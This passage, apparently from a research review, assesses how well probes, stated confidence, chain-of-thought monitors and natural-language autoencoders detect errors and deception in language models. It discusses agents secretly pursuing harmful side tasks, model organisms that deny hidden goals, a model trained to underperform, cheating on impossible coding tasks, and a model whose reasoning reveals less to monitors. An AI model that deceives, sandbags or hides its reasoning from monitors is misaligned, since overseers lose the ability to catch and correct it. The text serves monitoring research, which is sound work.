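Confidence did better than the probe on the five largest models, even though the comparison favours the probe by using its best result from five token positions. The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but the two figures in the table differ by 0.101.

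These results are compatible with Carmichael's, since a weaker signal can still add information to a stronger one. An operator can check whether it does by fitting one classifier to confidence alone and another to both confidence and the probe score, then comparing them on new replies. Roy and colleagues suggested combining the two signals but did not test the combination.

Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's real advantage is timing, because it can read the activations before the model writes anything. But the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer are available at the same moment, which makes the advantage smaller. The evidence that the signal is strongest at that point is also weak. The difference from the fifth position had a p-value of 0.012 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.038 for Qwen2.5-7B. They say the Pythia result survives a Holm correction for seven tests, but that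 would require a p-value below 0.0071.

### What interventions add

A probe's success at predicting errors from activations cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Roy and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added multiples of it to the model's activations just before it began to answer. They tried six sizes, from three standard deviations in one direction to three in the other. None of these changes corrected a wrong answer in any of the seven models.

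If a push of a given size corrected none of Qwen2.5-7B's roughly 180 wrong answers, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1.7%. The effect on accuracy was clearly negligible, but there are several possible reasons. The probe may detect something that accompanies errors without causing them. Or the direction may matter, but changing it at one layer and one position may be the wrong way to influence it. Roy and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish these two explanations. A third possibility is that the model lacks the answer. A push towards "truthful" can't supply a missing fact, and if it made the model answer "I don't know", the scoring would still count that as wrong.

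Removing a component can also give misleading results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher sets $B$ to 0, the output still equals $X$, so $A$ alone seems to explain the behaviour. If the researcher sets $A$ to 0 instead, $B$ alone seems to explain it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between them, because they are equally simple.

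A different intervention shows that both nodes affect the output. When $X$ is 0, forcing either $A$ or $B$ alone to 1 changes the output to 1. Only an explanation that includes both nodes predicts every result. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations. If removing the direction that a deception probe reads leaves the assistant's lies unchanged, the model may still use that direction along with a backup.

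If pushing the activations along the probe's direction makes the assistant more honest, the direction affects honesty in that setting, but the push may work by making the assistant more cautious in general. An operator who only wants to detect bad replies doesn't need causal evidence, because a probe that detects a reliable side effect of them is enough. Someone who claims that the probe measures the model's intention, or who wants to use it to correct the model, needs much stronger evidence.

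### Deciding when a model is lying

All of these checks need correct labels. Anyone can compute token loss from the text and the model's probabilities, but labelling a statement as a lie requires knowing what the model believes. If the assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to return a jacket when the policy says 30, it may be lying or mistaken. A probe trained with every false statement labelled as a lie could learn to detect mistakes.

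Researchers often try to solve this with model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal that they deny. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) takes up a concern raised by Smith and colleagues that these models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. A model trained to deny a goal may have learned only to produce the denial. If so, the label "lie" is wrong, and a lie probe that gives the denial a low score is correct. Reading the model's chain of thought can help verify a belief, but not if the reasoning is opaque.

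Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem in *Telling FIBS* by looking only for *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that the model believes to be false. This definition leaves out misleading but true statements and doesn't require an intention to deceive. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief, and the jacket example can illustrate each kind.

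1. **Evidence in the context.** The assistant has just looked up the policy, and the result says 30 days.
2. **Neutral questioning.** The assistant says 60 days when its instructions reward sales, but reliably says 30 when the operator removes that pressure and changes nothing else.
3. **Training.** Developers trained the model on material that it could predict well only by learning that the limit is 30 days.

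In the first case, anyone who reads the transcript can identify the falsehood. In the others, the same reply could be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another, so labeling it requires knowledge of the particular model.

### The best evidence for deception probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts, labelled almost entirely from evidence in the context or from well-known facts. In many transcripts, the user follows an honest or false answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies yes or no. All four combinations of honest and false first and second answers occur, so a probe can't succeed just by learning that "yes" is usually a lie. To score a new transcript, the researchers often append a similar question and take the difference between the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". Both versions share the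 same conversation, so the subtraction cancels any topic effect that is the same for both.

On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% for detecting steps after the agent had begun the harmful task. The best monitor that read the agent's actions had an AUROC of 97.7%. On BashArena, which consists of system administration and programming tasks, the best probe had 98.0% and the best action monitor had 97.6%.

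The design largely rules out the possibility that the probes just detect the secret instruction in the agent's prompt, which honest agents don't have. The negative cases include steps that agents with the instruction took before starting the harmful task, and these make up 29% to 38% of the negative cases on the three largest models. A probe that gave one high score to every step with the instruction and one low score to every other step would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.81 to 0.85.

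The AUROCs are close, but the gap was larger when false alarms were rare. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, so the false-alarm rate may differ on new traffic. The text monitors also had no access to the agents' reasoning, and several commercial models did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The results are good evidence that a probe that uses little compute can compete with a monitor that reads only actions, but they don't show that it beats one that also reads the chain of thought.

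In tests where the transcript doesn't reveal the lie, a probe has to detect something about the model itself. For one such test, Hollinsworth and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. The probes had to distinguish replies that followed the hint from replies that kept the original answer. On most of the larger models, the best probes did so almost perfectly.

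Another test used eight model organisms with hidden goals. In one comparison, two of them gave the same denial of the same goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. A text monitor can do no better than chance on identical transcripts, but a probe had an AUROC of 99.5%. The two models differ in their training, so the probe might be detecting that difference. A second comparison avoids this problem by using denials from a single model, some about its own goal and some about goals it doesn't have. For five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. These may be relatively clear cases, because the test kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged.

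*Did you lie?* had found probes ineffective on seven of these models, so a single probe's failure is weak evidence that the activations lack the information. The amount of training data can greatly affect a probe's performance. On Kimi K3, the AUROC of one type of probe rose by 0.175 when its training set grew from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This simple score had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, while the probe's was 90.8%. The probe's score clearly depends on more than the wording of the transcript, but on this test it was no more accurate than the score computed from the model's output.

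For one of the eight, a model trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal it denies. A probe for represented deception may score low when a model does not represent its conduct as deceptive. The explanation is reasonable, and they ran separate tests to support it. Without such tests, it could fit any failure, because a missed lie could always count as a sign that the model lacked the belief. An operator who wants to use the explanation needs evidence about the model's belief that does not come from the probe, such as the model's answers to the same question without any pressure to lie.

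## Checking what a model's own reports and reasoning reveal

An operator who can't see the assistant's activations can ask it how sure it is, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both signals are in ordinary language, which makes them easy to accept without checking. If the assistant writes that it is 95% sure a customer has 30 days to return a jacket, the operator still has to find out how often the assistant is right when it states that level of confidence.

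### What stated confidence predicts

If verbal confidence measures the chance that an answer is right, it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared that interpretation with the possibility that verbal confidence measures how likely the model is to keep its answer.

In the first stage of the experiment, the model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates its confidence in the answer, either by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or by giving a number from 0 to 100. In the second stage, the model is given the question and its answer again and chooses whether to send the answer to a user or respond "I don't know". The first stage doesn't mention this later choice. For comparison, Kumaran recorded the probability the model assigned to its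 chosen option, after temperature scaling on separate questions.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered questions without writing out any reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kumaran turned into multiple choice with four options, and from the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong answers was 0.62 to 0.80 for the token probability, but only 0.53 to 0.65 for the ten phrases and 0.50 to 0.68 for the numerical ratings.

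Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would send the answer. The table shows the AUROCs on SimpleQA, using the ten phrases.

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
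| Qwen 3 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across both question sets, the ten phrases predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher (median 0.13). For the token probability, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 (median 0.02). The second prompt had warned the model that some questions have no correct option. Without that warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, but its stated confidence still predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

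Kumaran reports p-values as low as 0.4%, but the tests treat eight combinations of model and question set as independent, although they come from only four models. With four independent units, the smallest one-sided p-value this kind of test can give is 1 in 16, about 6%. The agreement between models is better evidence than the p-values.

### Does the decision simply follow the confidence?

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence is only a rough estimate of correctness. Suppose a weather forecaster takes an umbrella whenever she puts the chance of rain above 50%. Her forecasts perfectly predict whether she takes an umbrella but only imperfectly predict whether it rains, even though they are forecasts of rain.

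The same can happen with a model. Suppose the assistant says it is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% sure of another 50, of which 25 are right. Its confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.60. If it sends only the answers it is 90% sure of, its confidence predicts which answers it sends with an AUROC of 1. The gap is 0.40, even though the confidence contains information only about correctness.

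Kumaran tests this rival explanation by fitting a linear regression that predicts stated confidence from the token probability, then examining the remainder. The token probability stands in for the model's evidence that the answer is right. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only evidence plus noise, the remainder should be noise and predict neither correctness nor the decision. If stated confidence also includes a separate readiness to commit, the remainder should predict the decision but not correctness.

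For the ten phrases, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness, which fits the second account. The reverse analysis, which removed stated confidence from the token probability, left a signal that predicted both the decision (median AUROC 0.63) and correctness (0.69).

But this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the evidence supports 75% confidence in each of two answers, but noise raises the model's confidence in one to 85% and lowers its confidence in the other to 65%. If the model sends only answers above 75%, it sends the first and withholds the second. Subtracting the confidence explained by the evidence leaves remainders of +10 and −10, which predict the decision perfectly but don't predict correctness. Noise therefore produces the same result as a separate readiness to commit, provided that the model's decision uses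 the noisy confidence, as the rival explanation assumes. The remainders would predict neither the decision nor correctness only if the noise affected the rating but not the decision.

Kumaran also gives weight to cases in which the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that answers with a higher remainder tended to be wrong more often. The subtraction itself accounts for some of these low AUROCs. Gemma 4 gave a numerical rating of 100 to 98.6% of its valid MMLU-Pro answers. Subtracting a multiple of the token probability from a nearly constant rating leaves a remainder that ranks answers in roughly the reverse order of token probability. The remainder's AUROC was 0.215, very close to the 0.205 that exactly reversing the token probability's ranking would give, since the token probability's own AUROC was 0.795. Kumaran treats these ratings as degenerate, but the same effect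 will occur to a lesser degree wherever many answers share one rating.

The results show that stated confidence is related to the later decision in a way that the token probability doesn't capture, but that it adds little information about correctness in these four models. In joint regressions, the unique contribution of the verbal ratings was typically about 2% of the explained variation in correctness. Whichever account is right, when the assistant says it is very sure, an operator can expect it to stand by its answer but should be much less confident that the answer is correct.

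Token probabilities aren't always better than stated confidence at predicting correctness, though. Kumaran repeated the experiment with four models that reason before answering, on four sets of questions. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence again predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with a median gap of 0.16. But it also predicted correctness better than the token probability did in four of the seven combinations where both were available. The reasoning has often determined the answer before the model writes the final token, so nearly all the probability goes to one option whether or not the reasoning was sound. An operator should compare both signals on labelled replies from the model in use.

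### Where the stated number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model's confidence rating has a more definite internal cause than imitation. The alternative is that the model produces a rating only when someone asks for one, perhaps by imitating how people talk about certainty. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and examined the activations at the line break immediately after the answer. Those activations can't depend on the request for a rating, because the request comes later and a token can draw only on earlier text.

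In the main experiment, they took the activation at the line break from a question the model was confident about and inserted it at the same place for a question it was unsure about. The stated confidence rose, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The opposite swap lowered it. Because any swap may disrupt the model, they also swapped activations between questions with similar confidence. Swaps between high- and low-confidence questions shifted the stated confidence more than these controls did, in both directions. Swaps at the next token had no such effect.

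In another experiment, pushing the activations towards high or low confidence had the most effect in layers 21 to 25 at the line break after the answer, and in layers 30 to 35 at the last token before the rating. A second experiment blocked attention from that last token to earlier parts of the text. With a short prompt, blocking attention to the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings, while blocking attention to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control did. The model seems to form the relevant state just after answering and retrieve it later. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to the information travelling through the tokens in between.

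This is good evidence that stated confidence reflects some internal state of the model, but it doesn't show what that state represents. Questions on which the model is confident may also concern more familiar subjects, and a swap would carry over that familiarity too. The state is not just a copy of the answer's token probabilities, since six measures based on them together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence.

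Kumaran's single-author paper examined the same position in Gemma 4. Before the model had seen the second prompt, a probe there predicted the later decision to send or withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. A model's activations should predict its own decisions better than they predict correctness, because the decisions come from the same network, whereas correctness can depend on a date or a name that the model never learned. A genuine estimate of correctness based on limited information would therefore show a similar difference.

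### Confidence while the model reasons

Operators of agents want a model to report doubt when it makes a mistake, so they can stop it or send it back. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested whether four small models do this while solving mathematics problems. After each step, the model wrote how confident it was that the step was right and that everything so far was right.

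Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each faulty solution. It could see the correct solution but not the confidence ratings. On 100 faulty solutions from an existing benchmark, it found the exact step in 85 and came within one step in 94. Theron checked 30 solutions by hand and agreed with Claude on 28. The analysis covers 2,017 faulty solutions, all to problems that the model solved in some attempts but not others.

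At the first error, the four models' average stated confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Llama's confidence fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of errors, compared with 4.1% of matching steps in sound solutions. The other three models' confidence fell that far at no more than 1.6% of errors. The judge's mistakes can't easily explain why these drops were so rare, because confidence was also flat in the steps around the error.

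The AUROCs in the table compare steps at the same position in different solutions, because Theron counts every step after the first error as off track, so later steps are off track more often. The step number alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, much higher than the AUROC of the model's confidence. The last two columns show how often the model reached the right answer after Theron replaced its ratings at the first error with 95% or 10%.

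| Model | Stated confidence at first error | AUROC for errors | Solved after 95% rating | Solved after 10% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 0.537 | 21.2% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 0.561 | 10.6% | 20.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.525 | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.500 | 2.0% | 24.5% |

The models' stated confidences also fail a consistency check that needs no labels. If five steps each have a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is $0.95^5$, or 77%. The models mostly gave their confidence in the latest step as their overall confidence. At the first error, Qwen's overall confidence exceeded the product of its step ratings by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

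The last two columns show that the models respond to doubt even though they seldom express it. A confidence rating inside the reasoning may therefore change what the model does next, because the model reads it. An operator who adds such ratings to the assistant's reasoning should check how they affect its answers.

Injected doubt can also spoil good work. In Llama, a 10% rating on a sound step reduced the share of problems solved from 81.8% to 68.8%. If a share $\pi$ of a monitor's warnings are right, warnings help on balance only if

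$$\pi > \frac{\text{loss on sound steps}}{\text{gain on wrong steps}+\text{loss on sound steps}}.$$

For Llama, this is $13.0/(10.2+13.0)$, or 56%. Theron's figures give 36% for Qwen and 67% for Mistral. A monitor whose warnings were right 40% of the time would help Qwen slightly and harm the other two. These thresholds may be too low, because they are based on the gain over an injected rating of 95%, while a real monitor would replace whatever the model had written. Llama solved 13.4% of problems with its own ratings, so the gain from doubt over those ratings was 7.4 points instead of 10.2. If the loss on sound steps stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 64%.

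All four models are small, and none had the extensive training in backtracking that reasoning models receive, so the results don't show that larger models have the same weakness. They are still a reason to test stated confidence step by step before relying on it.

### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

A chain of thought contains much more information than a single number. A reader may want it to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Monitoring requires only a weaker property called monitorability, which means that a reader can tell from the text whether the model did what the monitor is meant to detect.

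Suppose the assistant writes, "The policy says 30 days, but she's more likely to buy if I say 60." A judge can flag the reply from this sentence even if the assistant picked 60 for some other reason. A faithful account of the reason would be useless to a judge if it were written in a private shorthand the judge couldn't read. Monitorability therefore depends on the judge and the property being monitored as well as on the model.

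OpenAI measures monitorability by multiplying the monitor's sensitivity by its specificity. The judge in the running case has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.988, so its score is 0.79. A monitor that flags a random share $q$ of cases has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$, so it scores $q(1-q)$. This is at most 0.25, and it is zero if the monitor flags everything or nothing. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above guessing, unlike an AUROC of 0.5.

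The score doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, which makes it easier to compare tests with different mixtures of cases. But two judges with the same score can produce very different numbers of false alarms. A second judge with a sensitivity of 0.988 and a specificity of 0.80 would also score 0.79. In a week with 20 deceptive and 1,980 honest replies, the first judge would flag 24 honest replies and the second would flag 396. An operator should report sensitivity and specificity as well as their product.

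The product needs an interval too. For a sensitivity $q_1$ from $m_1$ positive cases and a specificity $q_0$ from $m_0$ negative ones, the standard error is approximately

$$q_1q_0\sqrt{\frac{1-q_1}{q_1m_1}+\frac{1-q_0}{q_0m_0}}.$$

If a judge flags 80 of 100 deceptive replies and 3 of 300 honest ones, the monitorability score is 0.79 with a standard error of 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.87. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, whereas most of the uncertainty in the prevalence estimate from the same labelled set came from the specificity. An operator who wants a more precise score therefore needs more examples of deceptive replies, which are harder to find than honest ones.

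### What a hint can and can't establish

To measure sensitivity, researchers need cases where they know what influenced the model. A common method is to ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, and check whether the reasoning reveals the hint's influence.

Suppose the model gives answer B in 30% of runs without the hint and 60% with it. In 100 runs with the hint, 60 end in B. At most 30 of these runs would have ended in B anyway, so the hint accounts for at least 30 of the 60. In general, if the rate rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the share of B answers due to the hint is at least

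$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}.$$

Here that is one half. The true share could be higher if the hint also stops the model from answering B in some runs, for example because it looks like a trick. The hint would then have to produce B in more of the other runs to make up for those. In the extreme case, all 60 are due to the hint. The rates alone can't narrow the range or show which answers the hint caused, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without it.

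This makes the monitor's sensitivity uncertain even when the two rates are known exactly. Suppose the hint accounts for exactly 30 of the 60 answers. The monitor catches 27 of those and flags one or two of the others, so its true sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. If the researchers treat all 60 answers as positive cases, they will record a sensitivity of about 47.5%, and the monitorability score will be 0.45 instead of 0.86. In general, if a share $r$ of the supposed positive cases are real, the measured sensitivity is

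$$r\,q_1+(1-r)(1-q_0),$$

assuming that the monitor flags the other cases at its usual false-positive rate. With $r$ anywhere from 0.5 to 1, a measured value of 47.5% is compatible with a true sensitivity of 47.5% to 90%. More runs would not narrow this range.

More runs make the estimated rates more precise. With 20 runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the minimum share due to the hint is zero to 77%. With 200 of each, it is 36% to 61%. A better design uses hints with a much larger effect. If the hint raises the rate from 2% to 90%, it accounts for at least 98% of the answers, and treating them all as positive cases introduces little error.

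Researchers may instead keep only the cases in which the model gave another answer without the hint and B with it. Random sampling can produce such switches even when the hint has no effect. If the model ignored the hint and gave B 30% of the time in both conditions, $0.7\times0.3$, or 21%, of the pairs would still show a switch. In the original example, 42% of the pairs would. If the runs are independent, the answer without the hint gives no information about what the model would have answered in the hinted run had the hint been absent, so the guaranteed share in the filtered sample is still only one half. Filtering helps when questions differ in how often the model picks B without the hint, because it favours those on which the model rarely does so.

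Repeating the question without the hint is a stronger filter. Hollinsworth and colleagues required the same answer in all ten runs. For a single question, that result is still consistent with the model picking the hinted answer up to 26% of the time without the hint (exact 95% bound). The average rate over many questions is probably much lower, and a fresh set of runs without the hint would measure it.

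Filtering by what the reasoning contains is worse. For one test of their probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged. Researchers can't use such a set to measure that monitor's sensitivity, because it excludes every lie the monitor missed.

**Supposedly impossible tasks.** Another way to obtain positive cases is to set a task that no honest method can complete, such as writing a program that passes tests which contradict its instructions, and to count every pass as cheating. But suppose the model passes 50 times, and ten of those passes use a legitimate solution that the designers overlooked. A monitor that flags all 40 cheats and none of the legitimate solutions would get a sensitivity of 80% instead of 100%. The model may also misread the contradictory instructions and write what it takes to be the requested program. Its reasoning would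 then contain no sign of an intention to cheat, and the test would record a monitoring failure even though there was no such intention to detect. Somebody therefore has to inspect a sample of the passes before counting them.

### When a model reveals less

In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra reveals less incriminating information in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Astra has a lower monitorability score. For example, if a monitor's sensitivity fell from 80% to 40% while its specificity stayed at 98.8%, the score would fall from 0.79 to 0.40.

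Estimating the real change requires cases in which Astra misbehaved, and these are harder to find when it behaves better. In the test with planted decoy systems, Sol's attacks give researchers many positive cases for a monitor that reads its reasoning. Astra made no attacks, so researchers can't use this test to estimate a monitor's sensitivity for Astra. They could instruct Astra to attack, but a model's reasoning may openly discuss an instruction and still leave out misconduct that nobody asked for.

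An operator can rely less on the reasoning text by also checking outputs and tool use. If a chain-of-thought monitor flags fewer cases while an action monitor flags as many as before, the reasoning has probably become less revealing. If both flag fewer cases, better conduct is a more likely explanation, although the model might also have become better at hiding its actions.

### Written explanations of activations

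A natural language autoencoder is meant to give a readable account of a model's activations without relying on what the model writes. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into an English explanation, such as a statement that the user is asking about trademark compliance. A second, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into a vector. Developers train the two together so that the reconstructed vector points in nearly the same direction as the original.

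The draft paper *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that this training rewards explanations that identify an activation but does not require them to rule out a false alternative. Denamganaï tests one released system, which explains activations from the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He scores each explanation by converting it to a vector with the reconstructor and measuring how close that vector is to the real activation.

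The first test compared each explanation with explanations of activations from eight other conversations. The correct explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons, so the system clearly captured what each conversation was about. Because the comparisons came from only 40 conversations, a cautious 95% upper bound on the share of conversations with any failure is about 7%.

The second test used rivals that differed from the original explanation in a single claim. For example, one rival differed only in having "copyright" in place of "trademark". The original scored higher in only 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

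The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, based on 35 conversations, and the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%. The result is compatible with guessing and with being right nearly three times in four. Treating the roughly 200 comparisons as independent would have given a standard error of about 3.5 points and an interval of 53% to 67%, which would wrongly seem to rule out guessing. If the true figure is near 60%, a study would need about 120 similar conversations for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%.

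Denamganaï predicted that the interval would include 50% and counts the result as a success. This is a weak test, because an interval is more likely to include 50% when there are fewer data. A better prediction would be that the whole interval lies below some useful level of accuracy, such as 75%. The upper end of the observed interval is just below 75%.

Other measurements help explain why the scores are insensitive to a false detail. The reconstructed vector was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. A rival account with one false claim increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for an account of another conversation. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The system therefore penalised rewording a true account more than making one claim false with almost no change in wording.

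The two models might instead have developed a private code, so that the reconstructor misread text written by anyone else. Denamganaï checked this by having another model rewrite the explanations without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting an explanation of another activation would, so a private code isn't the main problem. But some rewrites still had large effects, with about 5% moving the reconstruction more than 25% as far as a substitution would.

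The test also depends on the original explanation being true. If the verbaliser had invented the detail about trademarks, changing it to "copyright" would replace one false claim with another, and there would be no reason to expect the original to do better. This may explain some of the apparent failures.

Denamganaï describes the result as an upper bound on what a person could get from the explanations, because the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser and the score uses the real activation. This doesn't follow for the comparison in the draft, because a person who had read the explanation would see the word "trademark" in it and choose the original account every time, whether or not the claim was true. The experiment shows that a close reconstruction can't confirm the individual claims in an explanation. For example, if an explanation includes the claim that the assistant plans to mislead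 a customer about her refund, the reconstruction might be almost as good with "help" in place of "mislead".

That example goes beyond the evidence in one respect. All the rival explanations concerned facts that a reader could check against the conversation. A judge with the transcript might therefore have done better without any access to activations, but Denamganaï had not yet run that comparison. Claims about plans and intentions could be easier or harder to distinguish. Testing them would require a model whose intention the researchers already knew, and pairs of explanations that differ only in the intention they describe.
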